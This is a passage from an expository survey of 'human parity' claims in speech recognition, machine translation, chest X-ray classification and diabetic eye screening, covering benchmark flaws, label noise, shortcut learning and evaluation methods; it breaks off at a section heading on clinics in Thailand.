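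Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM (2017) tried to confirm the claim in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. They hired three transcribers with good records and had a fourth, senior transcriber check the work. The first pass took 12 to 14 hours per hour of audio, and the check took nearly two more.

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
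| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1%, 5.2%, 5.6% | 6.8%, 7.6%, 7.8% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM used the best of its three transcribers as the human standard. Choosing that transcriber after scoring makes human performance look slightly better than it was. The choice affects the result on Switchboard, where IBM's system beat the weakest of the three. It makes no difference on CallHome, because even the weakest transcriber's unchecked work, with an 8.7% error rate, was well ahead of both systems.

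Most of the disagreement about CallHome seems to come from words that transcribers left out. Saon and colleagues found that their best transcriber dropped far fewer words than Microsoft's had. Professional transcribers often skip a repeated "I" or a stray "and", and most customers would not mind. According to *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021), IBM's transcribers had studied the guidelines for this kind of data and knew about the experiment. So Microsoft measured professionals doing routine work, while IBM measured selected professionals taking great care. Microsoft's follow-up, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), calls the human error rate a "moving target" and cites IBM's lower figures.

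The Switchboard part of the test also favoured the systems. Saon and colleagues point out that 36 of its 40 speakers appear in the training data, some in as many as eight other conversations. A system could learn those voices in advance. On CallHome, where the style of talk also differed from that of most training calls, both systems made nearly twice as many errors.

### Correcting the Switchboard transcripts

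By 2022 the lowest published error rate on Switchboard was 4.3%, from another IBM research system. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) rescored that system's saved output after hiring a professional linguist to check the reference transcripts against the recordings and correct them. The linguist could consult transcripts from four commercial human services but none from a machine, so machine output could not influence the corrections. Most of the changes undid a formatting fault. A script supplied with the test had expanded every contraction into two words, turning "I'm" into "I am" whatever the speaker had said, so one misheard contraction could count as two errors.

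The IBM system scored 4.63% with the original files and 4.39% with later official lists of equivalent spellings. Correcting the transcripts lowered the score to 2.72%. The researchers then changed the scoring rules, mainly by accepting either form of a contraction and ignoring hesitations and murmurs such as "uh-huh", which lowered it to 2.30%. The corrected transcripts account for about 70% of the total fall. The rest is more a matter of taste, since "uh-huh" is a real sound that only some users want transcribed.

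These choices also affected which product looked better. The lead changed between Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial services three times as Faria and colleagues moved from one setting to the next, and Microsoft's was half a point ahead under the last setting.

The human services had error rates between 4.3% and 13.0% on the corrected test. TranscribeMe's "verbatim" service had the lowest rate and cost $2.75 a minute, while its "first draft" service had the highest and cost $0.79. About 97% of the words in each transcript were right, but the cheaper one left more out. Some of its errors may come from the scoring, because the transcript did not mark who was speaking.

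On these recordings, IBM's 2022 system was more accurate than all four human transcription services that Faria and colleagues bought. It had the advantage of receiving the calls already cut into separate utterances. But the same segmentation improved the commercial systems by at most 1.3 points, and IBM's lead over the best human service was 2 points, so the segmentation probably doesn't explain the lead.

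### When the system makes fewer errors than the transcriber

Once a system reaches that level, ordinary reference transcripts are no longer accurate enough to rank it. As with photograph labels, a system that makes the same mistakes as the reference can outscore a more accurate one.

Suppose the reference transcript of a 1,000-word recording has 50 wrong words. System A gets 20 words wrong, all of which the transcriber got right, so a program comparing the two transcripts counts 70 mismatches. System B gets 30 words wrong, but 25 of them are identical to the transcriber's errors. The program counts only B's other 5 errors and the 25 transcriber errors that B did not repeat. B's measured error rate is 3% and A's is 7%, although A is more accurate.

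In general, if the system's true error rate is *s* and the reference's is *r*, the score can fall anywhere from the difference between *s* and *r* (when as many errors as possible coincide) to their sum (when none do). With *r* at 5%, the limits are:

| True error rate | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 3% | 7% |
| 3% | 2% | 8% |
| 20% | 15% | 25% |
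| 31% | 26% | 36% |

Scoring against the transcripts will certainly rank the 20% system ahead of the 31% system, but it may not rank the systems at 0%, 2% and 3% correctly. The ranking of two systems is guaranteed only if the true gap between their error rates is more than twice the reference's error rate, or 10 points here. The gap between two systems that both make fewer errors than the transcriber is always smaller than that.

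The number of errors that coincide depends on the kind of error. Xiong and colleagues trained their system mostly on transcripts made with "quick transcription" guidelines, and earlier work had found an error rate of 9.6% for quick transcripts of similar calls. Their system still reached an error rate of 5.8% on Switchboard. Careless slips differ from one transcriber to the next, so a system trained on thousands of hours of speech can average them out, but it can't average out a mistake that most transcribers make in the same way.

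### Other recordings, and sentences that nobody spoke

Results for recordings outside the famous test were much worse. In 2020, four years after the first parity claim, Koenecke and colleagues tested five large companies' commercial systems on interviews with Black and white Americans (*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*). The average word error rate was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers. Newer systems still do better on some kinds of recording than others. In mid-2025, the leading system on Hugging Face's Open ASR Leaderboard, a public comparison of speech recognisers, was NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen. Its error rate was about 1.6% on clearly read audiobooks and about 10% on recorded meetings.

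Word error rate can also hide rare but serious failures. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested Whisper, a speech recogniser OpenAI released in 2022, on about 13,000 clips of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. About 1% of the transcripts contained entire phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The researchers classed 38% of these inventions as harmful because, for example, they described violence or made up facts about someone. The inventions were more common for speakers with aphasia. The researchers found nothing comparable in several competing services.

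Invented sentences barely change the average word error rate. If 1,000 clips have 20 words each and ten of the transcripts contain an invented ten-word sentence, those sentences add 100 errors over 20,000 words, which raises the rate by half a percentage point. Leaving out a hundred "ums" would raise it by the same amount. A reader without the audio is unlikely to notice an invented sentence, because it can be perfectly fluent.

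A later version of Whisper still had the problem. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) used Whisper-large-v3 to transcribe YouTube clips lasting 30 to 50 seconds. When it invented text or left out the punctuation, they used the older large-v2 instead. They don't report how often it invented text. The systems in their study then translated the clips, and speech was the hardest kind of material, probably because of errors in the transcripts.

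### Microsoft's parity claim for Chinese news

In 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft claimed human parity for machine translation in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with an English translation and scored the translation from 0 to 100. The researchers defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations. By that test, their best systems matched professional translators.

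Läubli, Sennrich and Volk replied the same year in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They gave Microsoft's output and the human translations to professional translators, who chose the better of the two or called a tie. Some raters saw single sentences and others saw whole articles. When the question was which translation better conveyed the meaning of the Chinese, the answers were:

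| What raters saw | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |

The difference between machine and human translation was statistically significant for documents but not for single sentences. A system that translates one sentence at a time can give a company two different English names in one article, an error that readers can notice only when they read the sentences together. The original test also had a weakness besides lack of context. On fluency, the professionals preferred the human translation in both settings, so the crowd workers had missed something that professionals could see even in a single sentence.

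Toral, Castilho and colleagues examined the choice of texts and raters in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, also from 2018. Half of the "Chinese" test sentences had been translated from English for the test. Translated text tends to be plainer than original writing, so it is easier for a system to translate back into English. On the sentences originally written in Chinese, Toral and colleagues found evidence that the human translations were still better than the machine translations. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and they distinguished human from machine translations more clearly.

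The organisers of WMT, an annual conference that tests many translation systems on the same new texts, have acted on these points. For the 2025 round, Kocmi and colleagues used only texts originally written in the source language, presented them as whole documents and hired professional raters.

### Marking the errors one by one

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) records what a rater objected to, which an overall score from 0 to 100 doesn't show. As *Beyond Prompts* (2026) explains, raters mark each faulty stretch of text and give it a category and a severity. A formula then turns the marks into a score. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used a version of MQM that deducts 1 point for most minor errors and 5 for most major ones. A smooth translation that reverses the meaning of one clause therefore loses 5 points, while a clumsy but faithful one with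 three minor errors loses 3. A rater giving a quick overall impression may well prefer the smooth one.

Freitag and colleagues had professional translators grade English-to-German and Chinese-to-English output from top systems in WMT's 2020 round, with the whole document in view. Their ranking of the systems differed substantially from the one WMT had obtained from crowd workers. Unlike the crowd workers, the professionals also rated the human translations clearly above the machine translations.

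This may be partly because crowd workers prefer literal translations. In an experiment with German-to-English output, *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found that crowd workers ranked human translations lower when they departed from the reference, and favoured literal machine versions. Good translators often rearrange sentences, so raters who see a reference but not the source text may mistake a skilful rearrangement for an error.

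MQM takes time, so WMT used a lighter method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), for most languages in 2025. ESA raters mark errors in the text as major or minor without categorizing them, then give a score from 0 to 100. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) tested both methods and reports low agreement among human annotators, with large differences between languages and kinds of text.

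### WMT's results in 2025

In WMT's 2024 round, the human translation was in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs, according to *Findings of the WMT2024 General MT Task* (2024). A group consists of entries whose scores are too close to separate statistically. In 2025, the human translation was in the top group for 6 of 15 pairs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system in 14 of the 15.

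Results varied widely between languages. The human translation into Icelandic scored 20 points out of 100 higher than Gemini and was alone in the top group, while the human translation into Serbian was in the fourth group. Different agencies translated into different languages, which may explain part of this variation. The lower human placing is also not a clean measure of one year's progress, because the language pairs changed between the two years and the organisers deliberately chose harder texts for 2025. For news, speech and social media, they used a program to predict how hard each text was to translate and kept the hardest ones.

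Automatic metrics could not have replaced the human raters. Kocmi and colleagues combined several such metrics, some of them trained to predict human judgments, to choose which systems humans would evaluate. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on these metrics for all but one language pair, but human raters ranked it considerably lower.

### What a parity claim has to specify

The phrase "as good as a human" is vague enough to fit almost any of these results. To make a claim that others can check, researchers would need to state which people did the work, how they were chosen and paid, and whether the figure is their average or their best. They would also need to describe the inputs, including who selected them and whether the system had been trained on the same speakers or texts. Finally, they would need to state who judged the results, how much context the judges saw, which errors counted,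 and how small a difference the test could have detected. IBM's 2017 result meets this standard. On calls between strangers, its system made slightly more errors than the best of three hand-picked transcribers whose work a senior colleague had checked.

The size of the difference a test can detect matters most when parity means "no significant difference", because a weak test makes that result easy to get. Suppose a system is truly 4 points worse than a translator, and scores for individual passages have a standard deviation of 25. With 100 passages each, the standard error of the gap is about 3.5 points, and the test will usually miss the gap. With 1,000 passages each, the standard error falls to about 1.1 points, and the test will almost always detect it.

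Better judging, like more passages, can separate systems more finely. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-rated eight systems that WMT's ratings had split into only two groups, one of them containing seven systems. The researchers' own version of ESA separated them into six groups, and a more detailed method into seven. Even in the finer ratings, the systems surpassed the human translation on accuracy.

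Individual ratings of translations are very noisy. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from Tencent, reports scores by ten professional annotators for 651 translations between Chinese and English. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. The average annotator agreed with the experts' final order of two translations of the same text 54.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The experts had produced that order by revising the annotators' scores, which should have raised the agreement.

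A human translation that ranks first in one evaluation can lose that place when it is judged again. WMT's 2025 raters put the human translation from English into Japanese alone in first place. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators rate the human version and nine systems again on 97 passages from that test, varying how many translations a rater saw side by side. The human version came fifth when raters saw one translation at a time, tied for fourth when they saw two, and came third when they saw three or four. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a system called Algharb scored higher than the human version every time. Gemini led it by 1.4 to 4.9 points, while two raters typically differed by 17 to 20 points on the same translation. The raters, the scoring guidelines and the selection of passages had all changed since WMT's test, so it isn't possible to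 say which change lowered the human translation's rank.

For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have raters compare translations side by side. It also encouraged the translators producing the human entries to start from machine output and correct it, and it commissioned no human reference for many language pairs. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that an automatic judge gave human corrections of machine output the best average rank of all entries in that round, while translations that people wrote from scratch ranked in the middle. The corrected versions may be more polished, or the judge may give higher scores to text that stays close to the structure of the source. Human ratings would be needed to tell which.

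## Chest X-rays: high scores from the wrong features

In speech and translation, researchers paid people to write the references. For some of the largest public collections of chest X-rays, researchers instead used software to extract labels from reports that radiologists had already written as part of their hospital work. ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), contains 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 findings such as pneumonia and collapsed lung. Systems trained on collections like this do about as well as radiologists on new X-rays from the same hospitals, according to *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026). Part of that performance comes from features unrelated to disease.

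### Labels extracted from reports

Software that labels X-rays from their written reports can misread the reports. For *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) built a program to label X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and tested it on 122 reports that people had labelled by hand. It recognised 34 of the 41 reports marked positive for pneumonia and wrongly labelled 7 of the other 81 as positive. The test compared labels with reports, so it could not detect anything the radiologist had missed or left out.

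Labels with the same name can also follow different rules. The Mount Sinai program counted a finding as present if the radiologist raised it as a possibility, a looser rule than the NIH's. The pneumonia label appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's. Zech and colleagues attributed the difference to the labelling rules and to Mount Sinai's sicker patients, but could not say how much each contributed.

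Radiologists also tend to leave out findings that don't matter for the patient in front of them. This probably explains a pattern that *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes in MURA, a collection of limb X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. Among the images a radiologist rechecked, 92% of those with a fracture had originally been labelled "abnormal", compared with only 60% of those with worn joints.

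Kale and Bajwa (2026) recount in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* that a radiologist who reviewed ChestX-ray14 found that some X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show patients whom doctors have already treated. The air around the lung is gone, but the tube that drained it is still in the picture. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found a cruder error in PadChest, a large Spanish collection, which included a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases.

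### A pneumonia detector that could recognise the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained the same kind of neural network on X-rays from the NIH, from Mount Sinai, and from both, then tested each version on held-out X-rays from those hospitals and on a third set from Indiana University. They scored the networks by AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher pneumonia score to a random X-ray labeled as pneumonia than to a random one without that label. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

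| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Performance was significantly lower at an outside hospital in three of the five comparisons. (Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to detect a modest drop.) The system trained on both hospitals (bottom row) scores 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.805 and 0.733 when ranking patients within each hospital. Around nine in ten of the pooled pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, compared with about a fifth of the other X-rays. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH one, gives an AUC of 0.861.

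Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell hospitals apart, and it named the right one for all but 14 of 30,450 test X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right helped, but most other parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, another network separated emergency-department X-rays from ward X-rays without an error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and their patients had different rates of pneumonia.

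To test whether networks exploit such differences, the researchers drew new samples in which 5% of all patients had pneumonia but varied how those cases were divided between the two hospitals. With equal rates at both hospitals, the system scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 in Indiana. The stronger shortcut produced a much higher score on the pooled test, with no sign that the system had become better at detecting pneumonia.

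### COVID-19 detectors and the markers on the film

Early in the pandemic, several groups built COVID-19 detectors from separate collections of positive and negative X-rays, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites, and negative images from ChestX-ray14. The detector did well on held-out images from those sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

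Simpler models, which might have relied less on shortcuts, lost as much performance. The Spanish positives were labeled from laboratory tests and might have had no visible disease, so the researchers also counted only those in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained.

DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive patient and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds. The detector probably used some real signs of disease too, but they concluded that these accounted for a minority of its performance.

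### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

The chest tube is a subtler shortcut because it is associated with the disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14 to detect collapsed lungs. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest tube. The radiologist then recorded which collapsed-lung patients in the test set had one, and 80% did. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest tube and 0.77 for those without. Patients without a tube are the ones who need a diagnosis, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

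Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call such unlabelled groups within a label hidden stratification. Suppose a hospital tests a system on 10,000 X-rays with these results:

| Patients | X-rays | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain in place | 400 | 380 |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 100 | 40 |
| No collapsed lung | 9,500 | 9,215 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,635 |

The system is right on 96% of X-rays and finds 84% of collapsed lungs, but it misses 60 of the 100 untreated patients. If its makers retrained it and it then found all 400 treated patients but only 25 of the untreated ones, its overall sensitivity would rise to 85% and its accuracy would rise slightly. Both scores would improve even though the system would be more dangerous, missing 75 untreated patients instead of 60.

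### What a correct answer tells a rater

The drain plays the same role for this system as the bank beside camera 7 did for the nature reserve's fox detector. A radiologist can confirm that a "yes" is correct without learning whether the system used the edge of the lung or the drain beside it.

The answers can reveal whether the model detected the disease or the tube only in untreated patients and in patients who have a tube but no collapsed lung. Even then, one wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake. The radiologist who found the problem in ChestX-ray14 examined many mistakes together and noticed what the patients had in common. The word "pneumothorax" (the medical term for a collapsed lung) on each label did not help reveal that pattern.

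Longer answers don't necessarily solve this. Kale and Bajwa tested models that take an X-ray and a question and reply in text. HuatuoGPT-Vision often wrote that the lungs were "well-expanded" when one had collapsed, an error a radiologist could catch by looking at the image. Other models correctly answered "yes" and described the visible edge of the lung. A model could write the same reassuring description even if a tube had triggered the "yes".

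### Equal scores, different systems

In Zech's pooled data, the shortcut raised the test score, so training favoured it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes underspecified training procedures, which can produce many systems that score equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. The test score gives no basis for choosing between these systems, and which one a team gets may depend on the random numbers used to start training.

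Suppose two systems are tested on X-rays of the same 500 collapsed lungs, 400 with a chest drain and 100 without. System A finds 320 of those with a drain and 80 of those without. System B finds 380 with a drain and 20 without. Both find 400 in total, so if they raise equally many false alarms, their scores are identical. But in an emergency department where no patient has a drain yet, A would find 80% of collapsed lungs and B would find 20%. A test set ten times larger would not reveal this difference unless someone recorded which patients had drains.

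D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect by training the same system repeatedly with different random starting values. Fifty versions of ResNet-50, an image classifier, had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The researchers also trained ten versions of a system that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. Performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of these photographs didn't fully explain the extra variation. The evidence of a similar effect across skin types, in a system for skin conditions, was weak and exploratory.

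Shortcuts and underspecification need different remedies. Developers need to change the data if a shortcut improves the score. If several systems get the same score, the developers may already have a good one and need another test to find it.

### Larger training sets and general-purpose models

More data helps if it breaks the correlation between the shortcut and the label, but more X-rays from the same hospitals may repeat that correlation. *RadJEPA* (2026) describes a model trained on about 840,000 chest X-rays from five public collections, and it still lists hospital-specific biases and findings that tend to occur together as possible sources of shortcuts.

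The drain problem has persisted in models trained on X-rays paired with written reports. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of these models in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, and five ranked collapsed-lung cases better when the patients had drains. The exception, CXR-CLIP, can hardly be counted as a success because it had done no better than chance at detecting collapsed lungs in another collection.

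Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap for one of the six, MedCLIP, after training a simple classifier on top of it. Its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But their drain group included patients who had a drain and no collapsed lung, so detecting drains would not help a system identify collapsed lungs within either group. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that MedCLIP ignores drains. The drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung also came from software, which had missed a drain in three of the five images the researchers inspected.

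*RoentMod* (2025) used a program to add signs of disease to real X-rays. When the program added one disease, many publicly available models also raised their scores for other diseases, as if they had learned that a patient with one disease is likely to have others. Training on the altered images reduced this effect.

General-purpose training on unlabelled X-rays seems to help a system work at a new hospital. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, compared two versions of a network, one first trained on ordinary photographs and the other on unlabelled chest X-rays. After further training on NIH labels, the X-ray version did better on images from Stanford, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.82. These are single figures without error margins. In a separate test, the researchers could still recover clues to an image's source from the models'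 internal representations.

Kale and Bajwa's results show how uneven newer models can be. They put 6,048 yes-or-no questions to five open models, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases for each of seven findings. MedGemma had the best average accuracy, 70%, but found only 38% of collapsed lungs. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL found none of the 432 collapsed lungs, and none of another 432 that a radiologist had outlined by hand. Their average accuracy was barely above the 50% expected from guessing, which was some sign of a problem, but MedGemma's average gave no indication that it missed most collapsed lungs. A larger MedGemma found 57% of them, while a Qwen model ten times the size found 4%. The study did not include the largest commercial models.

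### Testing at other hospitals

Testing a system on X-rays from other hospitals can expose a shortcut that works only at the original one. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) describes a tuberculosis detector that was nearly perfect on held-out X-rays from its own source and much worse on two outside collections. The test has to measure sensitivity at the threshold the system will use, as well as AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients. Chapagai and colleagues trained a network on NIH X-rays and tested it at Stanford, where it ranked patients almost as well. But at the threshold chosen on NIH data, its sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to under 1%, or one of 121 cases.

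A good outside result is harder to interpret. The same network's average AUC rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, probably because five radiologists had agreed on the labels there. Some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. Hospitals everywhere use chest drains, and DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. The makers of general-purpose models may also have already trained them on the "outside" data. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* rules out one collection as an independent test of a model called CheXficient for this reason.

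If a model does worse in an outside test, further training on local X-rays may help. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports that such training closed much of the gap in an earlier study in Thailand.

### Subgroups and altered images

Auditors can score a subgroup separately only if someone has recorded who belongs to it. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that audits based on hospital records miss unrecorded differences in the image signal. The recorded groups can also suggest the wrong cause for a performance gap. Earlier work had found a gap between men and women in how well systems detect collapsed lungs. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) balanced the two groups for chest drains, and the gap was no longer significant.

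Software can suggest which groups of images to examine. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered collapsed-lung X-rays by the network's internal representation of them. Chest drains appeared in 17% of the images in a high-error cluster and 84% of those in a low-error one. The same method found nothing useful in the limb X-rays.

Altered images give more direct evidence of cause, because only the edited feature changes. But someone has to suspect that feature first, and the edit itself may disturb the system, which is why DeGrave and colleagues compared their marker swaps with random patches. Kale and Bajwa used a broader test that doesn't require suspecting a particular feature. They replaced each X-ray with one from a different patient with the opposite label and checked whether the answer changed. This can show that a model barely uses the image, as with Qwen2.5-VL, but a model that relied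 on drains would often change its answer too, and so pass.

### Explanation maps

An explanation map colours the parts of an image that most affected a system's output. DeGrave and colleagues discovered the left-right markers with the help of such maps, and argued that hospitals should require explanation tools before using a system. But they looked for patterns across many images and confirmed their suspicions by editing images. A doctor with one map for one patient can't see whether a pattern repeats across images.

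Chapagai and colleagues tested whether maps can warn of individual errors. The brightest point of the network's map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined for 58% of findings at Stanford. Radiologists asked to mark a single point managed 89%. The researchers then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. At the NIH, this was no better than chance at separating correct "yes" answers from false alarms, with an AUC of 0.484, while the system's own confidence scored 0.646. Adding the map measure to a warning based on confidence made no useful difference at any of the three sites, and in Hanoi it made the warning worse. (The measure could not have exposed the drain shortcut in any case, because a chest drain is in the chest.)

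The network's confidence helped modestly in identifying false alarms. In Hanoi, 57% of its "yes" answers were false alarms. The rate was 42% among the half of those answers with the highest confidence, and 50% among the half whose maps concentrated most on the chest.

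## Diabetic eye screening: from expert panels to clinics

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness, and early treatment can preserve sight for longer. Many health services therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes every year or two, and someone checks each photograph to decide whether the patient should see a specialist. Researchers often took their labels for chest X-rays from old reports, but Google hired ophthalmologists to grade retinal photographs one by one. Researchers later studied the resulting system in clinics in Thailand and India.

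### Five grades and one decision

Graders commonly use an international scale with five levels: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. A retina whose only damage is microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessel walls that look like red dots, counts as mild. Bleeding inside the retina usually raises the grade to moderate. In the proliferative stage, fragile new vessels grow. Graders also check for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. An ordinary photograph doesn't show the swelling directly, so they look for yellowish deposits nearby.

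A screening programme typically refers patients with moderate or worse retinopathy, or with signs of oedema, so there are three possible outcomes: refer, don't refer, or retake a photograph that is too poor to grade. These outcomes don't cover anything else that may be wrong with the eye. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites an earlier finding that 44% of patients in remote screening for retinopathy had some other eye disease. A grader can correctly report "no retinopathy" for such a patient, who may then go home with the other disease untreated.

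### Google's first tests

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) described the system in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. A panel of 54 US ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded about 128,000 photographs, each three to seven times. At least seven ophthalmologists graded each photograph in the two test sets, and their majority decision became the reference label.

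The system gives each photograph a number between 0 and 1, and its developers choose the threshold above which it recommends referral. Gulshan and colleagues reported results for two thresholds.

| Test set | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,963 photographs, US | Higher | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| 9,963 photographs, US | Lower | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| 1,748 photographs, France | Higher | 87.0% | 98.5% |
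| 1,748 photographs, France | Lower | 96.1% | 93.9% |

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 80 need a referral. At the US rates, lowering the threshold would let it find about six more of them, but it would also send about 43 more healthy people to a specialist. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many specialists there are, which the test doesn't measure.

### Three specialists discuss their disagreements

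A majority vote settles disagreements without finding out who was right. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, tried full adjudication instead. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 new photographs independently, then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until all three accepted one grade. Three other ophthalmologists graded the same photographs but did not join the discussion. The researchers scored everyone on the 1,813 fully gradable photographs, using the adjudicated grades as the reference labels for moderate or worse retinopathy.

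| Who graded | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Each retina specialist, before discussion | 74–82% | 99% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88% | 99% |
| Each ophthalmologist | 75–76% | 98–99% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 84% | 98% |
| Google's improved system | 97% | 92% |

Each specialist had missed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the cases that all three later agreed on. A majority vote caught some of these, but 25 of the 210 cases were found only in the discussion. The system's sensitivity was much higher than any specialist's, but Google had set its threshold low and it raised many more false alarms, so the higher sensitivity doesn't make it a better grader. After accounting for the threshold, Krause and colleagues judged the system to be about as good as individual doctors.

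A retina specialist also examined the 193 disagreements between the ophthalmologists' majority and the adjudicated grades. Missed microaneurysms caused 36% of them, and artifacts, such as dust on the lens that looks like a lesion, caused another 20%. In 16%, the graders saw the same spot but disagreed about whether it was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, which can determine whether the disease is graded mild or moderate.

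Some disagreements were about the grading rules. The scale doesn't specify whether a photograph with numerous haemorrhages near the centre is moderate or severe, so the specialists agreed on narrower definitions as they worked. They had also been judging oedema using two different distances from the centre of the retina. All three said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than doctors usually do. Another panel might have defined some grades differently, and Krause and colleagues suggest comparing panels as a next step.

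Adjudication also changed the systems' measured accuracy. The 2016 system's AUC (the ranking score used for the X-ray systems) was 0.952 against the specialists' majority decision and 0.942 against their adjudicated grades. The AUC of a version that used sharper images fell further, from 0.978 to 0.960. The final system, whose settings Google had chosen partly using other adjudicated photographs, scored 0.986 against both.

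The weaker majority labels had also hidden a real improvement. A microaneurysm may fill a single pixel in the small images that the 2016 system used and about seven in the larger ones. When Krause and colleagues increased the resolution, the AUC for mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades, but hardly changed against the majority decision. A majority of the specialists had first graded as healthy 58 of the 125 photographs that they finally called mild, so a system that detected the microaneurysms in those 58 would have been marked wrong.

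Full adjudication is slow and expensive, but Google didn't need much of it. The specialists adjudicated only 3,737 photographs, which the developers used to choose between versions of the system. The training set was separate and had more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades.

### Clinics in Thailand

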